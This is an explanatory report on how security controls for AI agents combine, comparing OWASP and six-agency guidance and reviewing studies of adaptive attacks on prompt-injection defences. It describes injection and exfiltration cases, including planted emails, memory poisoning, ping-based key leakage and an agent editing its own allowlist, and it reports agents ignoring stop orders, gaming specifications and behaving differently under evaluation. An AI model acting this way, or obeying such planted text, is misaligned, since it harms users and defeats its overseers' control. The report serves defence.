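# How security controls for AI agents work together, and how an organisation can choose a package

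## What can go wrong with an AI agent, and what the main controls do

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, with little or no human involvement. A chatbot returns text for a person to read, whereas an agent can send a message, delete a file or make a payment itself. An error or an attack can therefore lead directly to an action, and security agencies advise organisations to use several controls together. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, is one example. Four controls recur in it and in similar guidance: oversight of what the agent does, least privilege, continuous validation, and testing for unwanted bias. Combining them adds little protection if the same weakness can defeat all four, so their combined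 value depends on whether they fail for different reasons.

### An assistant that answers email

An assistant that reads a user's inbox and can send replies is built around a large language model, a program trained to continue text. The model only produces text, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. Some of its text takes the form of a tool call, which is a request to run a command, read or write data, or use another service. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop.

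Suppose the user types "answer the routine messages from last night". The software combines this request with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool in one long text. The model responds with a call to search for unread mail. The software runs the search and appends the results to the text. The model then issues a call to open the first message, the software appends its contents, and the model writes a reply and issues a call to send it. The cycle repeats until the model reports back to the user.

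This running text is the assistant's working memory, and it has a maximum length. When a long job fills it, many agents replace the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Some assistants also keep notes from one session to the next, such as the user's preferences or the names of regular correspondents.

To act on the mailbox, the software needs credentials, usually a secret token that it sends to the mail server. The server checks the token but has no information about why the model issued the call, so it cannot distinguish a reply that the user wanted from one that an attacker prompted.

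### Four sources of harm

Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads, written to make the model treat it as an instruction. An attacker needs no special access to target an email assistant, because anyone can put text in front of the model by emailing the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack found by a model that OpenAI had trained to search for attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. The attack begins with an email directing the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. In the demonstration, the user later asks the agent for an out-of-office reply. During that task, the agent reads the planted email and sends the resignation letter on the user's behalf.

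Prompt injection is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as natural language in one sequence. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that labels and separators between the parts help but do not create a hard boundary. Training the model to ignore all outside text would not solve the problem either because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, an agent has to follow some outside text, such as a tool's documentation, to work at all. An attack differs from useful guidance in where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that organisations may never be able to mitigate prompt injection fully, CyberScoop reported.

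Memory can prolong an attack. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case in which an untrusted document or website could plant an instruction in the long-term memory of the ChatGPT app for macOS, and the app would then keep sending the user's conversations to an attacker's server. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) observes that no single session in this kind of attack contains evidence of both the planting and the harm.

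An agent can also do damage without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on a real inbox. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until told. According to Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost in the process. The agent started deleting mail in bulk. Yue told it to stop several times within about three minutes, but it carried on. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that Yue reportedly had to end the process on the host computer.

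In other failures of this sort, the agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the wording of a request but defeats its purpose. This is called specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. An email assistant told to clear the inbox could archive everything unread. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a real case in which an assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. After investigating a group of security incidents, Anthropic reported a recurring willingness in its Claude models to do harm to finish a task, which it called recklessness.

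Drift is a slower problem, in which the system's behaviour or inputs change over time and make earlier test results unreliable. It can happen even if the assistant's owner changes nothing. The supplier may replace the model with a new version, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that suppliers of closed models often do this without notice. Or customers may begin to write about a product that did not exist when the owner tested the assistant. An assistant that handled complaints sensibly in March could be promising refunds too freely by September, even with no fault in its code. Chu argues that people can detect the most gradual kind of drift only by comparing behaviour across hundreds of sessions.

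Finally, the assistant may treat groups of people differently without good reason. It might give full answers to messages in fluent English and curt ones to messages with mistakes typical of non-native speakers, or rank complaints lower when they come from people with certain surnames. Each reply can look acceptable by itself. Recipients can't detect the difference because they would have to compare many replies, and each of them sees only one.

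### What each control does, and when

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access and actions its task needs, and enforcing that limit outside the model. Someone sets the permissions before the task begins, and the mail server, or a program in front of it, checks each tool call against them before the action happens. OWASP's *General controls*, guidance from a non-profit foundation for software security, gives the example of an assistant that summarises incoming mail. The assistant should have read-only access, and only to mail its user may open. With a read-only token, the assistant cannot send the resignation letter, whatever the model has read. An assistant that has to reply needs more access, perhaps permission to answer the sender of the message and nobody else. For agents that run code, a sandbox serves the same purpose. It is an enclosed environment that limits which files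 and networks a program can reach.

Permissions do not distinguish a good use of an allowed action from a bad one. An assistant that is allowed to answer customers can still give them wrong answers. In OWASP's phrase, such rules define "what is permitted, not what is wise". Permissions can also leave attackers a route that nobody had thought of as an action. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a hidden instruction in a message made the assistant search for private data and encode it in a harmless-looking link, which sent the data out when the user clicked it. Read-only access to the mailbox would not have prevented this, because the assistant's answer contained the data.

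Oversight means that people, or automated rules and models, check the agent's actions and can stop or undo them. The check can come before an action. Atlas, for example, is designed to ask for confirmation before it sends an email. It can also come during a task, as when a monitor halts an assistant that has started writing to every contact in the address book. Afterwards, someone can go through the log and restore deleted messages, but they can't take back a message that the recipient has already opened.

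A human reviewer can judge only what the screen shows, so a draft may look fine to someone who has not read the thread behind it. OWASP also lists lack of expertise and lack of involvement as limits of human review. Another limit is approval fatigue, where people pay less attention because they must approve many mostly harmless requests. Automated checks avoid this fatigue, but their designers cannot specify every form of unwanted behaviour in advance.

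Continuous validation means repeating a fixed set of tests on the system before and during use to detect changes in behaviour. The owner of the email assistant might keep a few hundred old messages, some with planted instructions, and run the assistant on them after every model update and at regular intervals in between. A jump in the number of promised refunds would show up in the test results, ideally before many customers had received one. The tests run before deployment and between real tasks, so they don't block individual emails.

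Tests on stored messages also miss whatever those messages do not contain. Some attackers tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a rare trigger appears, and OWASP notes that such models often pass validation by design. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. A fixed test set also reveals changes in the assistant much better than changes in the mail. If customers start asking about something new, the old messages will keep producing the same reassuring results.

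Bias testing measures whether the system treats groups of people differently without good reason. A tester can send the assistant pairs of messages that differ only in the writer's name, then compare the length, tone and content of the replies over many pairs. Like validation, it happens before use and at intervals afterwards, and it cannot block an unfair reply. It misses any group that the tester did not think to compare. It also does not show the cause of a difference, which could be the training data, a change in the developer's instructions or an attack. OWASP includes bias testing among its security controls because the cause could be an attack.

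### Fixed rules and estimates

Some controls enforce a fixed rule outside the model. For example, a mail server always refuses a send request made with a read-only token, however persuasive the email that prompted the request. Other controls estimate whether something looks harmful. For example, a filter for planted instructions may be a model that scores each incoming message, with software that blocks any message scoring above a threshold.

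Controls that estimate whether a message is harmful make some errors because harmful and harmless messages can have the same wording. For example, "Please forward last month's invoices to this address" is a routine request when the company's accountant sends it, but an attempted theft when a stranger does. A strict threshold blocks the accountant's request too, which raises the false denial rate, the share of legitimate actions that a control blocks. The owner can lower that rate by loosening the threshold, but more harmful messages will then get through, and no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

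An attacker can reword a message until its score drops. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a model-based check that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, which leaves 1% for attackers to exploit. Because attackers deliberately look for that 1%, the check's average performance on ordinary messages is a poor guide to how well it will stop them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore prefer fixed rules wherever the security requirement can be expressed outside the model. The model may propose an action, and ordinary software decides whether to allow it.

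Fixed rules can also fail when software enforces them perfectly, because the rules themselves can be wrong. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its list of permitted commands mistakenly let the network command ping run without approval. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent use ping to leak secret keys inside the address lookups that the command makes.

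Many controls combine a fixed rule with an estimate. If software holds every outgoing email until a person clicks "approve", the hold is a fixed rule and the person's decision is an estimate. A prompt instruction such as "ask before deleting" counts as an estimate, however strict the wording, because it works only if the model follows it.

### Defence in depth and shared causes of failure

Defence in depth means using several controls so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. In the email assistant, a filter might discard most planted messages, narrow permissions might limit what the rest can do, and a confirmation screen might catch an odd letter before it goes out. Chu proves that a control that reads only one part of the system, such as the text of incoming mail, cannot detect an attack that enters through another part, such as the long-term memory. This is nearly true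 by definition, since the proof assumes that the control and the attack share no data. The result is a good reason to use more than one control, but it does not show how much protection a second one adds.

Two or more controls can share a cause of failure, meaning that one weakness or event defeats them all at once. Multiplying their separate failure rates then underestimates the chance that they all fail. For example, if an assistant and its filter run on the same model, wording that misleads one may well mislead the other. This is a reason to follow OWASP's advice that a model judging an agent's high-impact actions should come from a different model family.

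Controls can fail together for mundane reasons. Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file, and Christodorescu and colleagues report that planted text could make it add commands to the list it ran without approval. That change defeated both the limit on commands and the human check. Yue's two safeguards, the instruction to wait and the later orders to stop, also shared a weakness, because both worked only if the model obeyed them. Ending the process did not depend on the model, and it worked.

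## Two published packages: the OWASP AI Exchange and the six-agency guidance of 2026

An organisation that wants controls with different weaknesses can start from published lists. OWASP maintains a catalogue of controls for AI systems, and six government cyber agencies issued joint guidance on agents in May 2026. Both recommend limits on access, human and automated checks, and repeated testing. They differ on whether testing for bias counts as security, and neither includes evidence of how well the controls work together.

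### OWASP's seven controls

The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online reference on AI security that began in 2022 and now runs to more than 300 pages. According to its *AI Security Overview*, the project has over 170 authors and has contributed 70 pages to a draft European standard for the EU's AI Act.

One group of controls in the catalogue limits the effects of unwanted model behaviour, whether or not an attack caused it. These controls follow from OWASP's advice to assume that some prompt injections will succeed despite the model's training and any filters.

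| Control | What it involves | Limits that OWASP states |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | People or automated rules check the system's behaviour and can stop or correct it | Designers cannot fully specify unwanted behaviour; human review is slow and costly, and reviewers may lack expertise or suffer approval fatigue |
| Least model privilege | Permissions outside the model restrict its actions and data | An agent can do harm with actions it has permission to take |
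| Model alignment | Training and instructions teach the model how to behave | The model may misapply what it learned, and attackers can manipulate it |
| AI transparency | Users learn roughly how the system works and what risks remain | Technical details can also help attackers |
| Continuous validation | Repeated tests reveal changes in behaviour | Backdoors with rare triggers pass the tests; results depend on the quality and integrity of the test data |
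| Explainability | The system's owner explains how it reached individual decisions | None |
| Unwanted bias testing | Test runs measure unwanted bias | OWASP leaves the methods to others |

Least model privilege and oversight are the main controls while an agent is running. OWASP describes permissions as preventive, whereas oversight detects unwanted behaviour and responds to it, for instance by halting the agent or holding an action until someone approves it. An organisation can use both on the same action. For example, a purchasing agent might be barred from paying more than €5,000 and need a person's approval for any payment above €500.

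OWASP treats model alignment as a form of oversight inside the model. It lists alignment separately because alignment works only to the extent that the model learns and follows its training. Training can use many examples to teach complicated boundaries that are hard to state in a written rule, but it cannot guarantee that the model will respect them. For high-risk uses, OWASP therefore also calls for fixed controls outside the model.

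Transparency and explainability help by influencing how people use the system. A warning that untrusted documents can manipulate an agent might persuade a user to narrow the agent's permissions. OWASP acknowledges that users may be reluctant to do this, because working out the right permissions takes time and a task may fail if they are too tight. An explanation can stop a user from trusting a bad answer, but an agent's account of its own reasoning may be wrong or corrupted. OWASP therefore recommends comparing the agent's stated intentions with its tool calls.

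OWASP proposes four levels of human oversight according to risk. The agent may act alone, notify a user who can cancel, wait for a user's active approval, or be unable to start without a person. The software around the model has to enforce the wait for approval. For high-risk actions, OWASP recommends an approval token tied to the approver, the exact details of the action and an expiry time. If a person approves a payment of €400 and the agent then submits one for €4,000, the software rejects it.

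To reduce approval fatigue, OWASP suggests grouping minor requests, limiting the number of approvals in a session and checking for reviewers who suddenly approve far more than usual. It gives no figures for the size of the problem, though developers have measured it in coding agents.

Least privilege becomes less dependable when a model helps to set the permissions. Some systems use a language model to read the user's request and work out which actions the task needs. OWASP notes that least privilege then starts to overlap with oversight. Ordinary software still enforces the permissions, but the model estimates what they should be, and wording that misleads it could make them too broad. OWASP also describes a simpler mechanism that removes an agent's ability to write or send data as soon as untrusted material enters the task. This doesn't require anyone to judge whether the material is harmful,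 but it will sometimes stop legitimate work.

Continuous validation and the model it tests can fail from the same cause, because an attacker who can alter both the model and the test data can make a manipulated model appear to pass. OWASP therefore recommends storing the test data separately. Validation is useful only if someone can act on the problems it reveals. The owner can return to an earlier model version, restrict the system to safer tasks or add more oversight.

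### What the six agencies recommend

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners released the joint guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026). They wrote it for developers, suppliers and operators of agents. They sort the risks into five kinds and give an invented example of each.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity. Design and configuration risks come from decisions such as checking permissions only when the system starts. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent relies on old permission checks. An attacker takes over its scheduling component and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

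Behaviour risks include shortcuts, deception and manipulation. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and can write to almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, for example when one agent invents a result and the next accepts it as true. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision and nobody can work out which one made the mistake.

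These categories overlap. The update agent could delete the logs only because it had too much access, so its behaviour risk was also a privilege risk. An organisation that chose one control for each category could end up with five controls that all depend on the same permissions.

The agencies recommend overlapping layers of control, with checks wherever information enters or leaves the system. Some of their advice makes the layers less likely to fail together, such as denying agents write access to logs and having several independent monitoring systems compare an agent's reports with the system's own records. Their advice on approvals does less to prevent shared failures. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. But they don't ask for the approving agents to run on different models, so one deceptive message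 could mislead all of them.

Operators should deploy an agent in phases. The agent starts with little access and autonomy, and its operator extends both only when evaluations justify it, or withdraws them after failures. Designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. The agencies mention system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as candidates. Operators should also monitor the agent for bias, drift and other unusual patterns, and compare its current objectives with an approved baseline.

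The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task instead. This is in some tension with their detailed advice on high-stakes actions, and with their observation that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are cautious partly because of the limits of testing. They warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of security evaluations, and that these evaluations only partly reflect real conditions. They conclude that such gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. If they are right, phased deployment is less safe than it sounds, because it relies on evaluations to decide when an agent should get more access.

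### The procurement agent, control by control

To illustrate privilege risk, the agencies imagine an organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and it reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because the attacker is acting under the agent's trusted identity. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own.

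The agencies blame the attack on excessive privileges, implicit trust between agents and weak identity controls. They do not say which single control would have stopped it, but the scenario's details allow some reasonable guesses.

Narrower permissions would have stopped part of it. An agent that approves purchases has to read contracts but has no obvious need to rewrite them, so read-only access to the contract files would have blocked those changes. Payments are harder to restrict, because approving them is the agent's job. The organisation could allow payments only to registered suppliers and set a maximum for each one, but an attacker could still split a large theft into small payments. OWASP recommends keeping a running total for each session to catch this. Even then, the attacker could get some false invoices approved within the limit.

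Both packages also recommend checking permissions for each action instead of relying on a decision made at launch. This check would help if it compared the payment with a record the attacker could not alter, such as the original purchase order. If it confirmed only that the request came from the procurement agent, the payment would pass, because the request did come from that agent.

Human approval could have caught false invoices that fell within the limits, but only if the reviewer had information that didn't come through the agent, perhaps from the purchase order or a phone call to the supplier. An approval token would prevent the attacker from changing a payment after approval, but not from submitting a false one.

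Automated monitoring has a similar weakness. The agencies acknowledge that tools trained to recognise normal behaviour can miss an intruder who uses a trusted identity. An alert for the first payment to a new bank account would have been more likely to catch the intruder, because it doesn't depend on who appears to have made the request.

Continuous validation would probably have missed the attack. The attacker changed a tool, not the model, so a test that used a harmless copy of the tool would have given the same results as before. Checking the tool would have been more useful. The agencies recommend keeping a register of trusted outside components and allowing agents to use only tools and versions that someone regularly verifies.

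Bias testing would probably have found little. Even if the attacker had steered contracts towards one supplier, a test that compares groups of people would not normally compare suppliers. Model alignment might have helped if the tool's requests had looked suspicious, but a carefully worded request could pass as ordinary purchasing work.

Phased deployment would have limited the loss in the early months, when the agent could only recommend purchases. It would have offered less protection later, because an agent's good record does not predict whether an attacker will compromise a tool. Following the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks would have prevented the whole incident, because approving payments is not low-risk.

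The agent's trusted identity was a shared cause of failure because it let the attacker's actions pass the access checks and made the resulting logs look legitimate. A second monitor reading the same logs would have added little protection. A payment limit in the financial system or a phone call to the supplier would have added more, because neither relies on the agent's identity to judge a payment.

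### Whether bias testing is a security control

The OWASP AI Exchange gives testing for unwanted bias only two sentences, because it counts bias as a security concern only where an attack may be the cause. It divides responsible AI into four areas: responsible use, performance, impartiality and security. Performance and impartiality cover a system that is not under attack. Security staff should learn their own area first, and can then help colleagues who handle the others.

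The six agencies make no such division. They tell operators to look for signs of bias, drift and other anomalies, whatever the cause. They do not say which groups to compare, how large a difference matters or who should act on it.

One practical argument for OWASP's narrower view is that a security team has limited time and may know little about discrimination law or statistics. Treating every unfair result as a security incident could send the problem to people who cannot fix it.

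But a test result alone does not show why treatment differed. Someone has to find the difference before anyone can investigate whether an attacker caused it.

The agencies' approach has a different weakness. Anomaly monitoring looks for departures from normal behaviour, but bias from the original training data may have been present since launch, in which case it is part of normal behaviour and triggers no alert. Finding it requires comparing groups, as audits of hiring software do. Anomaly monitoring is better suited to bias that appears suddenly, including the attack-related kind that OWASP counts as a security matter.

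The disagreement is therefore more about who is responsible than about whether to test. OWASP recommends measuring discrimination as part of repeated model validation, and the OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* lists bias testing as one way to detect when a model in use is malfunctioning. One set of tests could serve both purposes if whoever runs them reports unexplained changes to the security team.

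### What both packages leave open

Neither package ranks its controls. OWASP tells organisations to start with the highest-risk threats and the cheapest effective measures. It warns that many controls are expensive, but it doesn't give prices or measure how much each control reduces risk. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They do not say which practices an organisation with a small budget should adopt first.

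OWASP's method does help to remove unnecessary controls. OWASP gives the example of an agent that could follow a planted instruction but has no way to send data to an attacker. If leaked company data is the only concern, OWASP considers the threat theoretical and adds no controls for it. The same agent would need more protection if it could delete files. The method therefore depends on a complete list of what the agent can do, including unintended ways to send data, such as the Copilot link that carried private data out of a mailbox.

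The OCC, a US bank regulator, goes further in sorting deployments by risk. Its framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026) includes illustrative controls and risk tiers for agents. An organisation can use tiers to identify which agents need the most attention, but not which combination of controls works best.

The larger gap is the lack of evidence on how well controls work together. Suppose a filter and a human reviewer each miss 10 out of 100 attacks. Together they miss none if they never miss the same attack, about one if their failures are independent, and all ten if they miss the same attacks. OWASP recommends testing controls in simulation, and the agencies recommend assessing whether agents can get around monitors, filters and human review, but neither publishes results that would show which of the three cases applies to any pair of controls.

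### NIST's unfinished overlays for agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more specific guidance. Its publication SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, and an overlay adapts a selection of them to a particular kind of system. In August 2025 NIST released a concept paper for a series of overlays, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). Two of the five uses it proposed to cover involve agents, one with a single agent, such as a coding assistant, and the other with a group of agents that coordinate their work. DHInsights reported that the overlays would assume an organisation already had basic security controls.

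The agent overlays remain proposals. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), a project page updated on 20 October 2026, lists both among the proposed uses but offers no draft of either. The overlay for predictive AI, which organisations use for tasks such as credit decisions, has progressed furthest. NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of it in January to collect comments before a first public draft.

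NIST has also renamed the project COSIS. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so the new name does not mean that the project has shifted to more powerful systems. The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they seem more likely to follow OWASP's narrow view of bias than the agencies' broader one.

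*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers part of the subject. It contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent breaks through its operator's controls without instructions from the operator or an attacker. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. One practice is to test and secure the monitors, which matters if an agent or a fault could disable both a control and the system that should report its failure.

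NIST (2026) released a separate draft on 9 November that classifies attacks on agents and the corresponding defences. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

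## How single defences perform when attackers adapt to them

OWASP and the six agencies recommend controls without saying how often each one fails. Researchers have measured failure rates for one group of controls, the defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Many of these defences stop nearly every attack in a standard test set, but far fewer of the attacks designed to beat them. Researchers call an attack adaptive when its designer uses knowledge of the defence, even if they know only which earlier attempts succeeded.

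### Twelve published defences, tested again

A team mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind retested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Some of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to produce forbidden content.

The twelve defences work in four ways. Prompting defences add text to the model's input, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Training defences teach the model to resist a collection of known attacks. Filters screen the model's inputs or outputs. The fourth kind relies on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON, for instance, runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. All twelve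 depend on how a model responds to text rather than on a fixed rule.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence by itself, following its developers' own evaluation where they could. For eight of the twelve, they used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works on a user's task in a simulated workplace and encounters planted instructions. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to succeed. They assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, and they checked successful attacks by hand. They also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

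The developers of most of these defences originally reported that the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, was near zero.

| Kind of defence | Results under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%, compared with as little as 1% for fixed attacks. RPO: 98% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign: 96%, compared with 2% for fixed attacks. Circuit Breakers: 100%. StruQ: 100% |
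| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%. PIGuard: 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON: 95%. Data Sentinel: failed in every case, although its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks |

Human contestants beat every challenge. On the subset of scenarios that both they and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants, as a group, in all of them. So even an automated adaptive test can make a defence look stronger than it is. The 100% does not describe a typical attacker, because a scenario counted as beaten if any one of hundreds of people succeeded.

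The rates in the table are not comparable across defences, because the benchmarks and attack methods differed. Some attackers also had information that an outsider would probably lack, such as a filter's confidence score. But this advantage does not explain all the failures, because the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without a description of how the defence worked.

Many of the texts that got past the filters contained nothing obviously harmful, so stricter filters could have caught them only by raising the false denial rate.

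### The US government's hijacking test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found a similar gap in a model without any added defence. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes tests of agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded only 11% of the time.

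CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of the test cases. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and messaging environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about an agent's workplace.

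CAISI also warns against relying on an average success rate. The five malicious tasks it looked at ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the tasks varied widely in both success rate and severity. Running a malicious program often succeeded and could enable further attacks. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that its consequences still justify protecting against it.

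### Why a score near zero sets no limit

Suppose a defence stops all 600 attacks in a test. If those attacks were drawn independently and at random from a larger population, a statistical rule of thumb says with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 600 attacks in that population, or 0.5%, would succeed. This limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way. An attacker doesn't choose at random and can keep trying until one text works.

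Let *s(a)* be the probability that attack *a* succeeds. A fixed test estimates the average of *s(a)* over a list of attacks written in advance. An adaptive attacker looks for the attack with the highest *s(a)* among all the texts they can find or write. The average over the list can be zero even if an attack outside it succeeds almost every time.

The 600 attacks may also provide much less evidence than 600 different attacks would. Benchmarks often combine a few hand-written attack texts with many different tasks, so a defence can do well by recognising those texts. This is more likely when developers use published attacks to build the defence.

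A low attack success rate is sometimes due to the model rather than the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence tested on that model with that attack would seem to work.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers published up to October 2025. It found that 14 of the 37 papers on attacks used automated optimisation, but that researchers still tested defences mainly against hand-written attacks.

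The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks also appears in newer models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated jailbreak and 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks, including nearly all of those that only disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the attacks that still succeeded adjusted over repeated attempts.

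### Defences placed outside the model

Because a model can misread text, some defences do not rely on the model's reading. In June 2026, Ma and colleagues compared ten defences of both kinds: four filters, two prompting defences and four systems that restrict what the agent can do. Their automated attacker had six rounds to improve each attack. It was told which attempts succeeded but not which defence was in use.

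The four restricting systems are Progent, DRIFT, CaMeL and ROPE. In Progent, a language model writes a list of permitted tool calls, and ordinary software enforces it. DRIFT compares the agent's calls with a planned sequence and uses a model to look for instructions that conflict with the user's task. CaMeL and ROPE track where each piece of information came from, so they can refuse a payment, for example, if the account number came from a stranger's email.

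The filters performed much worse against adaptive attacks. On agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28% against PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. Attacks succeeded less often on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, where the rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 4.6%.

Systems that restrict what the agent can do did better. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. The attack success rate against Progent on GPT-4o-mini was 7.7%, and adapting the attacks had not raised it. The rate against DRIFT more than doubled on each of the three main models, but reached at most 9%. Ma and colleagues found that adaptive attacks generally worked better against systems that use a model while the agent is running, as DRIFT does to look for conflicting instructions.

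This protection reduced the useful work that agents completed, even when nobody was attacking them. CaMeL caused the largest loss on four of the five models tested. DRIFT lowered the share of completed tasks by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and by 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE each lowered it by at most seven points. The filters PIGuard and Protect AI also cut completed work by a quarter to a half, partly by removing harmless content that the agent needed.

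Results also depended on how much the user left to the agent. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies the whole action, but if the user says "do everything on my to-do list", the actions depend on what an outside document contains. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified tasks and 54.2% of tasks in which outside content determined the action. An attacker can present a malicious action as one more item on the list, so it need not look like an intrusion. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of task, often because their rules allowed the agent only to read information.

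A smaller study from the same month is also encouraging, but it is weak evidence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% of the time with Progent. An adaptive attack aimed at the model that writes Progent's permissions did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to about 26%, and the agent needed roughly 15 times as many model calls.

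The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds defences of this type. They acknowledge that they used only one hand-written adaptive template, and that changing it to fool the permission-writing model may have made it less persuasive to the agent. The low rate could therefore reflect a poor attack as much as a strong defence.

Progent did worse in a later test. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) examined attacks that tamper with the user's own task instead of replacing it. Depending on the model and the kind of tampering, these attacks succeeded 9.8% to 24.8% of the time against Progent and 2.5% to 13.3% of the time against the full version of DRIFT. Without an attack, agents completed 75% of their tasks under Progent and 89% under DRIFT. Ma and colleagues had found instead that DRIFT interfered more with useful work, so an organisation should measure how much each defence interferes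 with its own tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues point out that systems restricting an agent's actions do not stop planted text from making it write a misleading summary, because no forbidden tool call takes place. These systems also have trouble with tasks in which the agent has to act on outside information, such as adding a meeting from an email to a calendar. Asking the user to confirm the action reintroduces approval fatigue. Wang and colleagues found that some defences look effective because they refuse or ignore outside information, which makes them unsuitable for tasks that depend on it.

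Even so, these systems fail for different reasons than filters do. The attacker must either do harm with permitted calls or get the permissions written too broadly. When a language model writes the permissions, misleading text can lead it to make them too broad.

### Rates for recent models

Developers publish some prompt injection results in system cards, the documents that report a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a defender success rate of 99.79% on internal tests with planted instructions, up from 96.23%. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red's attacks in these tests, so the score is weaker evidence of how Astra would perform against unfamiliar attackers.

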